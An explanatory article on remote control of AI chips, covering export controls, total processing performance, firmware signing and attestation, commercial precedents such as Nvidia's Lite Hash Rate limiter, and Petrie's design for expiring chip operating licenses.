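# Remote control of AI chip capabilities: licensing, restricting and verifying GPUs in the cloud and on the owner's premises

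## Chips, firmware and who can control them after sale

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of the chips discussed here are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Remote control means that someone other than the chip's holder, typically the manufacturer or a government, can limit what the chip does after it is sold. That party might stop the chip, slow it down, restrict how many other chips it can exchange data with, or close the account a customer uses to rent it.

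In the best-known designs for remote control of AI chips, the chip runs on a permission that expires, and the authority that grants it can decline to renew it. This differs from the kill switch that "remote control" suggests, which would turn off a distant machine on command. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri describe such an expiring permission in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and say they do not advocate shutdown at will.

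### Where the idea came from

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chips are an attractive target for regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. It also notes that a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making chips.

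Export controls apply at the border. The exporter checks the buyer against an official blacklist, but once the chips ship, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has them. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then sent them to China.

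In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, revised its rules in the Federal Register under the title *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS also asked for "hardware-based technical solutions that create the ability to limit training" of large models with worrying capabilities. As an incentive, it could exempt chips with such features from the controls, which might let their manufacturers regain a lost market.

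Two reports followed within three months. On January 8, 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Ten days later the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Its subtitle, which closely follows the wording of the request, refers to technical solutions to exempt items from export categories 3A090 and 4A090. CNAS used the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for the same family of ideas that RAND called "hardware-enabled", and by December CNAS was using RAND's term.

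Category 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and it sorts them largely by a number called total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, of the step D = A × B + C, a multiplication followed by an addition. Datasheets count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, one can multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved.

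Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that recurs throughout the literature, shows how the calculation works. Its datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in suitable data. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the values without sparsity are half as large. The export rule counts only dense arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut, so the 16-bit figure gives a TPP of about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 64 bits, the datasheet's best figure is 67 trillion, which would give a TPP of only 4,288, below the rule's main threshold of 4,800. But the rule uses the highest result when bit lengths give different ones, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

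BIS still uses TPP. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth and other conditions. But TPP measures theoretical peak performance, so it is the same whether the buyer studies proteins or trains a frontier model, and it doesn't change if a smuggler moves the chip to another country. Proposals for remote control try to govern what happens to chips after they are sold.

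Two kinds of license can apply to a chip, and it can have either without the other. An *export license* is a government's legal permission to ship goods. An *operating license* is a signed digital file that the chip must read before it will compute.

### The layers of a GPU server

Whether a restriction holds depends first on where in the machine somebody has put it, because different people can change different layers.

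| Layer | What it does | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and fuses | The circuits, and tiny one-time switches that can hold an identity number or a version counter | Nobody can redraw the circuits; firmware can burn further fuses but cannot restore a burnt one |
| Firmware | Starts the chip and controls its clocks, memory and links | The manufacturer signs new versions; the owner usually decides whether to install them |
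| Driver | Software on the host computer through which programs use the chip | The owner of the host computer |
| Cloud operator's software | Assigns machines to customers, records usage, opens and closes accounts | The operator |

Much of what follows relies on the fuses (eFuses). Each stores one bit, and writing it is permanent, so fuses suit a counter that should only go up. Chips have few to spare. James Petrie, an independent researcher who wrote one of the most detailed designs, guesses in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

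Most near-term proposals target firmware. Firmware sits below the software the owner ordinarily uses, but the manufacturer can still replace it after the sale if the owner installs the new version. A limit in the driver is much weaker, because the owner administers the host computer and can try an older or altered driver. A customer who rents a machine can run any program inside the rented space, but normally cannot reach the firmware or the operator's software underneath.

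### Signatures, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

Four security techniques keep these layers in place. All of them are ordinary features of modern computing.

A **digital signature** uses a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip and keeps the private key secret, using it to compute signatures for files. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature matches a file, but not to produce a new signature. Suppose Nvidia signs a firmware file that caps a chip's speed, and an owner edits the file to raise the cap. The old signature no longer matches the edited file, and the owner cannot make a new one.

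**Secure boot** performs that check at start-up, and the chip does not start if the firmware's signature is wrong. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a component called the CEC that authenticates the firmware before the GPU can boot from it. The owner in the example above could write the edited file into the chip's memory, but the GPU would then not start. iPhones use related protections, which is why they run only authorized software.

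**Rollback protection** stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware, which secure boot alone would accept because its signature is still valid. Suppose version 7 has no speed cap and version 8 adds one. An owner who dislikes the cap could reinstall version 7 unless the chip holds a counter that is set to 8 and blocks anything lower. Petrie notes that any signed version at or above the counter remains usable, so a flawed release can still be installed on every chip whose counter has not moved past it. Someone has to raise the counter on each of those chips and then confirm that it has gone up.

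**Attestation** can provide that confirmation. The chip produces a short report of its identity and firmware, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. Google uses this kind of method to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. A regulator could likewise check whether a buyer's chips run version 8. Attestation alone does not stop a chip from doing anything, and establishing the chip's location takes separate measurements.

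Manufacturers developed these features largely to protect the owner, for instance against a hacker who wants to plant malicious firmware. The proposals would use the same protections against the owner as well. The mathematics can stay the same, but the attacker can now be the owner, who has physical access to the machine and unlimited time. The signing key also becomes extremely valuable, because a thief who obtained it, or an employee who misused it, could make any firmware look legitimate.

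Petrie concludes that the H100 already has the features his design most needs, which are firmware verification, rollback protection and some memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. He infers this from a few lines in a product brief and acknowledges that public documentation is limited. CNAS also says that Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs have firmware verification and rollback protection, but adds that these would probably not withstand an adversary with physical access.

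### The parts of a restriction

Secure boot and related protections guarantee only that the chip runs the firmware the manufacturer intended. To restrict the chip's use, that firmware must implement the restriction. Any proposed restriction can usefully be divided into four parts: a *rule* that sets the limit, a *meter* that tracks use against it, a *throttle* that slows or stops the chip, and an *authority* that grants or renews permission.

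In Petrie's design, the rule is a number in the operating license that limits how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) a chip may run. His example allows one particular chip 10¹⁵ cycles. The meter counts the cycles, and the throttle is a firmware routine that halts computation when the allowance reaches zero. The authority is a regulator, whose public key is stored in the firmware so that the chip can verify that a license is genuine.

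Rented computing has the same parts in a more familiar form. The contract or the law states the rule, the billing system is the meter, suspending the account is the throttle, and the cloud operator is the authority, perhaps acting on a government's orders. A few restrictions need fewer parts. For example, a speed cap that the manufacturer fixes permanently needs no meter or renewal.

The separation is useful because the parts differ widely in maturity. Meters, for example, partly exist already. Ansari (2026), citing RAND's analysis in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over the links between chips. But engineers added them for debugging, and software can access them through firmware interfaces. Ansari therefore rates them the cheapest basis for metering but also the most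 vulnerable to falsification.

A restriction also fails if any one of its parts fails. An owner who can freeze the meter or disable the throttle doesn't need to forge a license. The licensing authority can fail without a technical attack, by licensing the wrong people or losing its key. Petrie would rather not give the chipmaker this role, because it might hesitate to deny licenses to its own customers.

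### Rented chips, cooperative owners and hostile owners

The same mechanism can be nearly trivial or close to hopeless depending on who has the chip.

**Rented chips** are easy to control. The operator owns the building, the host computers and the network, while the customer only has a login, so the operator can cut the customer off without the customer's cooperation or special hardware. Operators also hold much of the information they would need for a narrower restriction because, as Ansari notes, they already record chip-hours, types of chip, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Each operator's records cover only its own chips, so a customer who splits work among several operators is harder to detect, and chips on the user's own premises do not appear at all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also treats direct physical control of data centers as the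 simplest way to govern computing. It focuses on controls built into the chip because commercial and strategic pressures put powerful chips in places with little oversight.

**A cooperative owner** holds the hardware but accepts the restriction, or at least would lose more than it gained by breaking it. An example is a large company that wants to keep buying chips and keep its warranty. Such an owner installs firmware updates, sends attestation reports and allows inspections. Software and firmware that exist today, or that Petrie estimates could exist within about a year, may be good enough for this owner, since the mechanism mainly has to prevent mistakes, theft and quiet corner-cutting.

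A hostile owner might skip the update, disconnect the chip from the internet, open the casing and hire experts in attacking chips. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

Owners can also move from one category to another. The Malaysian shell company looked like a cooperative owner during inspections. A mechanism meant to deter smuggling has to work against whoever ends up with the chip, who may never have agreed to any restrictions.

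*Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes more finely among chip holders, describing **minimally**, **covertly** and **openly adversarial** settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, hardly anyone has a strong motive to attack the mechanism, and ordinary commercial security provides much of the protection needed. A covert adversary would cheat but badly wants to avoid being caught, while an open adversary doesn't mind being caught.

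Inspections can deter an owner who needs to keep tampering secret, unlike one who is willing to tamper openly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows from cryptography the condition that a covert adversary refrains from cheating when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a company could gain $20 million by unlocking its chips and would lose $400 million in future supply if it were caught. Inspections that catch more than one cheat in twenty would then deter it. This works even if the chip can be opened, provided that opening it leaves signs, a property known as *tamper evidence*, and somebody inspects it. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. It reserves full *tamper-proofing*, which is much harder to achieve,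 for later generations of chips and places that inspectors cannot easily reach.

Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. He concludes that the right standard in general is tamper evidence, modeled on international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right for a treaty among states that want to remain members, because even a very capable state has something to lose if inspectors find a broken seal. It works poorly for smuggled chips. Once the chips are somewhere no inspector will visit, the holder has little to lose from leaving evidence of tampering, and the only protection left is the hardware's physical resistance to it.

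## Chip features that manufacturers already license or limit

Computer and chip makers already restrict hardware that their customers have bought, usually so they can charge more for the full version. Nvidia sells licenses for sharing one GPU among several users. IBM sells servers with idle processors that customers can turn on with a code, and Intel tried for a few years to do the same with features of its server chips. In 2021 Nvidia tried to keep buyers from using its gaming cards for cryptocurrency mining. That attempt is probably the most relevant to AI chips, because the people it restricted owned the hardware and had strong reason to fight the restriction.

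### Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses

Large organizations often run many *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers, on one server. Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share a physical GPU, or assigns a whole GPU to one of them, which Nvidia calls pass-through. Nvidia sells licenses for different uses, from office desktops to AI computing.

The check runs in Nvidia's software inside the virtual machine. When the machine starts, it requests a license over the network from a license server, which holds a shared pool. It returns the license when it shuts down, so a company with 50 licenses can run any 50 machines at a time.

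According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 14 of the software, a machine that fails to get a license starts at full capability and then loses performance in stages. Twenty minutes after the machine boots, the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on its GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working, which effectively shuts down AI work, since it normally runs on CUDA. This gives an administrator a day to fix a broken connection to the license server. A regulator trying to stop determined evaders would probably want a shorter grace period.

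Nvidia also relies on its end-user license agreement for much of the enforcement. A company that assigns eight whole GPUs to one virtual machine for AI computing needs eight licenses, but the software checks for only one and leaves the other seven to the contract. For server-based office applications, Nvidia requires a license for each simultaneous user, but the software again checks for only one. In some other deployments the software checks for none, and Nvidia's status tool shows the machine as licensed even though it has not obtained a license from any server.

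The scheme also has a narrow reach. Nvidia's list of uses that need a license includes graphics work run directly on a server, without virtualization, but not AI computing run that way. A company that trains models directly on its own GPUs may therefore never encounter the license server. Nvidia is restricting a software product for dividing up GPUs, and the chip will compute without it.

Nvidia still sells these licenses. Its *Virtual GPU Software Quick Start Guide*, for releases 20.0 and 20.1, describes how customers can use a license server that Nvidia hosts or run one in their own data center. If a machine cannot reach either, an administrator can install a license as a local file. Each networked machine also needs a file that identifies its license server, and by default that file is valid for 12 years.

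A chipmaker can license GPUs, including those with no internet connection, and can make computing stop when a license is missing. For a regulator, the weakness is that the customer administers the machine on which the check and the throttle run, and may also run the license server. A bank or a hospital that buys virtual desktops will comply with the licensing anyway because it wants updates and technical support and doesn't want a dispute with its supplier, so Nvidia can trust it to count its own GPUs.

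### Dormant processors at IBM and dormant features at Intel

Under a scheme called *capacity on demand*, IBM ships mainframes and large Power servers with more processors than the customer has paid for, and the machine's own control software keeps the extra ones idle. To use them, the customer buys an activation tied to that machine. Some activations are permanent, while others last for a set period so that, for example, a retailer can cover a busy season or a bank can take over another site's work after a disaster.

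IBM's temporary activations resemble the expiring operating licenses that Petrie and CNAS propose for AI chips. When an activation ends, however, the IBM customer goes back to the capacity it originally bought, whereas an AI chip under Petrie's design would stop computing when its license expired. The chip's owner would therefore have much more reason to resist, and an administrative mistake could do much more damage. IBM's customers also tend to depend on IBM to maintain the machines that run their central business, which makes them unusually cooperative.

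Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server processors contained circuits for particular jobs that some customers had to pay extra to turn on. Intel first called the program Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. According to TechSpot, it covered features including Quick Assist Technology, for encryption and compression, and Software Guard Extensions, which protects a program's data from other software on the same machine.

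Intel (2022) describes On Demand as a process for activating additional processor features by license. It required a key certificate, which let the processor authenticate a permission, and an activation payload, which contained the permission. *tools arch x86* (Box, 2022), a contribution to the Linux operating system, provided a tool for loading both files into the processor. If the processor accepted them, it turned the feature on. Without them, the feature stayed off while the rest of the chip worked normally.

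Of the commercial schemes, Intel's comes closest to the operating licenses proposed for AI chips. The processor performed the check, so an owner could not bypass it just by replacing the loading tool. When Intel stopped maintaining the tool, outsiders could copy the code and continue developing it, but having the code does not let anyone produce Intel's signatures.

Intel appears to have abandoned the program. It archived the public code repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the supporting pages from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand, and suggests that it was likely dropped because it was unpopular. TechRadar notes that Intel made no formal announcement, so the reason is unconfirmed. Intel had already tried and dropped an earlier version, the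 Upgrade Service, which charged buyers of a cheap Pentium processor to unlock more of the chip's capabilities.

On Demand is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can build signed feature activation into a mass-produced processor, but it tells us little about security because few people had much to gain by attacking it. An owner who wanted faster compression could pay Intel, buy a different chip or do without. When Intel lost interest, the worst likely result for customers was that some optional features stayed off. But AI chips that needed a new license every few months would all stop working if the authority lost interest and stopped issuing licenses.

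### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid participants for performing a repetitive calculation. On February 18, a week before it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, Nvidia announced that the card's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut the *hash rate*, the speed of that calculation, by about 50 percent. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) presented the limit as a way to get the cards to gamers and announced a separate line of processors for professional miners.

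The driver detected Ethereum mining and slowed it. Detection was relatively easy because mining constantly accessed memory at random, unlike a game. Users could try to avoid the limit by altering the driver, but Nvidia claimed to have blocked this. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes a tweet in which Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". By this account, the card would refuse a driver that Nvidia had not signed.

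The limiter failed less than three weeks after the card went on sale because of Nvidia's own mistake. Nvidia gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing program a driver, version 470.05, containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that their cards now mined at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread across the internet.

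Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the signature check did not block the driver because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature. The driver also had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it. This release mattered so much because every earlier driver for the card had contained the limiter. The damage was only partial, though, because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the connection between the card and the computer.

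Nvidia responded in May 2021 by beginning to ship revised RTX 3060 cards and extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, reports that the firmware on the 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti required driver version 466.71 or later, a form of rollback protection that kept owners from going back to drivers without the limiter. This minimum would not by itself exclude the faulty driver, 470.05, because its version number is higher. Any protection against that driver must have come from some other change, but Nvidia shared few technical details.

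The revised firmware did not limit cards that people already owned, and Nvidia seems to have intended this. When it introduced the limiter, Nvidia told PC Gamer that it was not limiting cards already sold. The magazine speculated in *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* that doing so might have brought legal trouble. Wuebbling repeated the assurance in May in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, writing that the reduced rate applied only to newly manufactured cards with the LHR label.

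Miners then tried to recover the lost performance. In August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash announced a method that restored 70 percent of the full rate. Other programs used the capacity that the limiter withheld from Ethereum to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (May 8, 2022) reported that NiceHash's software now restored the full rate on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080.

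Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed the claim by testing an RTX 3080 Ti, which had managed 77 MH/s under the limiter and reached 108 to 110 MH/s with the new software. The 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which used a newer version of the limiter, stayed at around 65 MH/s. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* describes an update soon afterwards that restored 90 percent of the rate on the two remaining models, that card and the RTX 3050.

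In 2022 the hacker group Lapsus$ allegedly stole a terabyte of data from Nvidia and threatened to release it unless the company removed the mining limit, the news site Forkast reported. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia publish the source code of its drivers.

The contest ended on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. About a month later Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared the old and new drivers on an RTX 3080 Ti, mining a related currency with a nearly identical algorithm, and found that the rate rose from 75 to over 103 MH/s. In that test the limiter had cut the card's mining speed by about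 27 percent, well short of the advertised half. A card owner cited by TechPowerUp, however, reported that the speed doubled. The mining programs may explain the gap, since several could already recover part of the lost speed.

Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judges that the limiter somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners even though several programs broke it. By the time the cards were fully unlocked, an RTX 3080 Ti earned only about $3.50 a day from mining and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum was about to abandon mining. Nvidia wanted to steer some cards toward gamers during a shortage, so even an imperfect limit that lasted about a year may have been worth having.

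### What carries over to AI chips

A common objection to all these precedents is that a commercial scheme only has to deter customers who want support and fear a lawsuit, while a scheme for governing AI chips has to stop buyers who care about neither. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose security chip has held up fairly well, as an encouraging example. Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) replies that breaking an export control is worth far more to an adversary than breaking into a phone, so the adversary will invest far more in doing it.

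Nvidia's virtual GPU licensing and IBM's dormant-processor scheme work largely because of who their customers are. They are a reasonable model for cooperative owners, but a regulator would learn little from them about a smuggler's data center.

But Nvidia had little to threaten miners with when it limited mining on its GPUs. Mining was legal, and miners needed a working driver far more than a support contract. The limiter also cost them money every day, since Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. This is the one commercial case in which a GPU maker tried to restrict openly uncooperative owners. A mining software company beat the limiter within about fifteen months of its first launch. A government trying to train military AI would have more money, more expertise and a stronger motive.

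However, Nvidia put the limit in the driver, whereas most proposals for AI chips would put it in signed firmware or in the silicon. An attack on the driver does not show that the same attacker could have beaten firmware that checks its own license. The case is therefore better evidence against restrictions in drivers than against remote control in general.

Nvidia's accidental release is harder to dismiss, since it did not depend on the owner's resources. If a company signs faulty code by mistake, its signature check will accept that code, and this could happen with firmware as easily as with a driver. Expiring licenses would not help if the faulty release skipped the license check altogether. The manufacturer would have to raise the minimum version on every affected chip, and a hostile owner would decline the update. Rohlf makes the same point about security flaws in general, which are difficult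 to patch when an adversary has the device.

An export control can be worthwhile without stopping hostile buyers if it makes a large cluster slower and more expensive to assemble. Its value then depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 smuggled chips, and finding a software flaw costs $5 million but exploiting it on each chip costs almost nothing. The attack adds $500 per chip, which is trivial for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If every chip instead needs $20,000 of individual laboratory work, the attack costs $200 million. Rohlf argues that a governance mechanism should make attackers' costs rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, as in the second case. The mining unlock was an example of the first, because NiceHash did the work once and then anyone with a compatible card could download the result.

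He adds that the mechanism has to be in every chip powerful enough to matter, or the adversary will acquire chips without it. Nvidia had the same problem, because it never limited the RTX 3090, and the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards sold before the LHR versions arrived kept their full speed.

Nvidia also had an advantage that a regulator would lack, because Ethereum mining was easy to recognize. Training a forbidden model and training a permitted one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so they would be hard to tell apart from the arithmetic alone. Even with Ethereum, miners found that they could use the capacity the limiter left idle by mining a second currency at the same time. Petrie's design avoids this difficulty by counting clock cycles whatever the chip is doing, and Nvidia's later export versions, such as the H800 and H20, avoid it by having lower specifications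 for every program. Both approaches therefore also restrict uses nobody objects to, whereas Nvidia told gamers that the mining limiter would not affect their games.

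## How a chip that needs a renewable license would work

*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer porby, proposes a way for a regulator to build on Nvidia's driver licensing. GPUs for machine learning would run only properly signed drivers, and would stop working unless they received a periodic "green light" from the regulator. Owners would have to document how they got each GPU and let inspectors examine it. If an owner blocked an audit or could not account for the hardware, the regulator would stop sending the green light. Inspectors would rarely visit small companies, because a company with 16 H100s poses far less risk than one with 140,000.

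The proposal is meant for large companies in countries where such companies mostly obey the law. For them, the check would mainly prevent accidental violations and make the regulator's intent clear. porby writes that the proposal does nothing against "an extremely capable hostile actor in the limit", who has both the hardware and the software and unlimited time to defeat them.

One reader objected that a GPU that must keep contacting a regulator could not work in an *air-gapped* facility (one with no connection to outside networks), such as a laboratory that handles classified data. Another replied that the GPU would not need a connection, because the regulator could sign a license file naming the hardware and the permitted duration, and checking the file would require only a public key.

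The RAND report calls this kind of scheme *offline licensing*. Petrie's 2024 design is a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver in firmware. He offers it as a best guess at how to implement offline licensing quickly.

### The license file and the boot sequence

Each license in Petrie's design is a small file with four parts.

| Field | Content | What the chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | The one chip the license is for | It matches the chip's own ID |
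| License ID | A serial number that rises with each new license | It is higher than any the chip has used |
| Allowance | How many clock cycles the chip may run | It is a reasonable number, for example not negative |
| Signature | A value the regulator computes from the other fields | It matches them under the regulator's public key |

Suppose a chip has already used license 11, and its owner has loaded license 12.

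1. Secure boot checks the firmware. The regulator's public key is part of that firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature, and the chip would not start.
2. The firmware looks for a license that passes all four checks. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
3. If license 12 passes, the firmware records that the chip has used it, and then adds its cycles to the allowance. In the opposite order, an owner could cut the power between the two steps and use license 12 again.
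4. The chip works normally while the firmware subtracts cycles from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for license 13.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second) would use up in about 6.8 days. The chip would then stop. Ansari reports that chips in the RAND version would instead drop to 1 percent of their computing performance when a license ran out.

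In Petrie's account, to renew licenses, the owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, perhaps with a statement of who is using the chips and for what. If the regulator approves, it signs a batch of licenses. The manufacturer can then distribute them from its existing servers but cannot create any, because it doesn't have the regulator's private key. For chips in air-gapped facilities, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone can carry the licenses in on a drive.

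An owner of 10,000 chips with weekly licenses would need more than 1,400 new licenses a day. Software can easily sign that many, but the owner also has to get each one to the right chip on time. Timely delivery matters more in large training runs, because thousands of chips work in step and one that halts can hold up the rest. Petrie therefore suggests that each chip store several licenses in advance.

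If the regulator stopped issuing licenses, the chips would keep running until they used up the licenses they already had. Stolen chips would stop within days or weeks, unless the thief could get new licenses for them.

A smuggler with a front company might be able to keep smuggled chips licensed, because a license doesn't specify a location and the chip doesn't check where it is. A shell company in Malaysia could buy chips, send them to China, keep applying for licenses as if it still had them, and forward each license file to China. Petrie relies on the company having to lie in its applications and on surprise inspections, which could reveal that the chips are missing. If they did, the regulator would stop licensing those device IDs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making each renewal depend on other evidence, such as a report from the chip about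 its location or activity.

### What the chip should count

A license could limit something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a list of quantities a license could meter from the RAND report, on which Kulp was the lead author. An owner could find ways to use less of any of these quantities, though some could be reduced more than others.

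| Meter | What it tracks | How an owner could use less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Move work to the integer circuits |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | Move work to the floating-point circuits |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | Reuse data that is already on the chip |
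| Traffic between chips | Training or running a model on several chips | Do more work on each chip between exchanges |
| Traffic between the chip and its host computer | Loading data, saving copies of the model | Load and save less often |
| Energy | Overall use | Run at a slower, more efficient speed |
| Clock cycles | Overall use | Get more work out of each cycle |

Petrie chooses clock cycles partly because, of these measures, they are the closest to time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. Every AI chip can count them, and most probably have several internal clocks, so the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering. He also expects the firmware to be simpler to write than Nvidia's mining limiter, since it doesn't have to identify the chip's workload.

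Counting arithmetic operations would be closer to how laws define large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps on floating-point operations, the unit used for the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so that dangerous training could be halted worldwide. But the meter would have to cover every circuit that can do the work, and the regulator would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The regulator also couldn't tell from the total whether the owner was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

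A limit on cycles also limits arithmetic, because a chip can do only so many operations per cycle. In 6.8 days at its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 could do about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would need at least seven of Petrie's example licenses per chip to reach that threshold, and more in practice, because real training runs well below peak speed. The regulator would therefore have several chances to stop the run by declining to renew.

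The meter itself needs protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the performance counters on today's chips, which would defeat licensing. They want *secure meters* that reset only under permitted conditions, such as the start of a new license.

Using several meters together would make tampering harder. If the cycle counter showed an almost idle chip while the memory counter recorded vast amounts of data moving, the firmware could detect that one of them was wrong. Petrie says a failed check would then have to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license. A faulty sensor could trigger the same penalty for an honest owner, so the manufacturer would have to set the tolerances carefully.

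An accurate meter is useless if the firmware seldom reads it, or if the owner can disable the routine that halts the chip. Petrie suggests tying this check to operations that happen constantly and are hard to turn off. He offers no specific defense for the halting routine, because that depends on chip details that manufacturers do not publish.

### One fuse for every license

The chip must keep a record of the licenses it has used, even when it has no power. Ordinary flash memory can store that record, but an owner with access to the board can usually write to it. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because the owner could copy the flash memory before using license 12, run the chip for a week, and then write the old copy back. That copy has a valid signature from the chip and shows license 12 as unused. Security engineers call this a *replay attack*.

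In Petrie's more secure option, the chip burns a spare eFuse for each license, which leaves a record that nobody can reverse.

Fuses make an inefficient counter because they can't be cleared once set. Counting in binary requires clearing bits. Going from 3 to 4, for example, changes 011 to 100, which clears two. The chip therefore has to use one fuse per license, so 100 fuses can count only 100 licenses, while 100 bits of ordinary memory can represent 2^100 values. O'Gara and colleagues consider this practical only for rare events, such as license activations.

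If an existing chip has 100 spare bits, which is within the range Petrie guesses, it can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime. To cover five years, each license has to last a little over 18 days, or roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz. Licenses of 6.8 days, as in Petrie's example, would use up all 100 bits in less than two years. With only ten spare bits, each license would have to last six months, and the regulator would have little power to respond to an emergency. Daily licenses would need close to 2,000 bits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's 2025 proposal for new hardware, gives that figure for a version that stores its license count on the chip.

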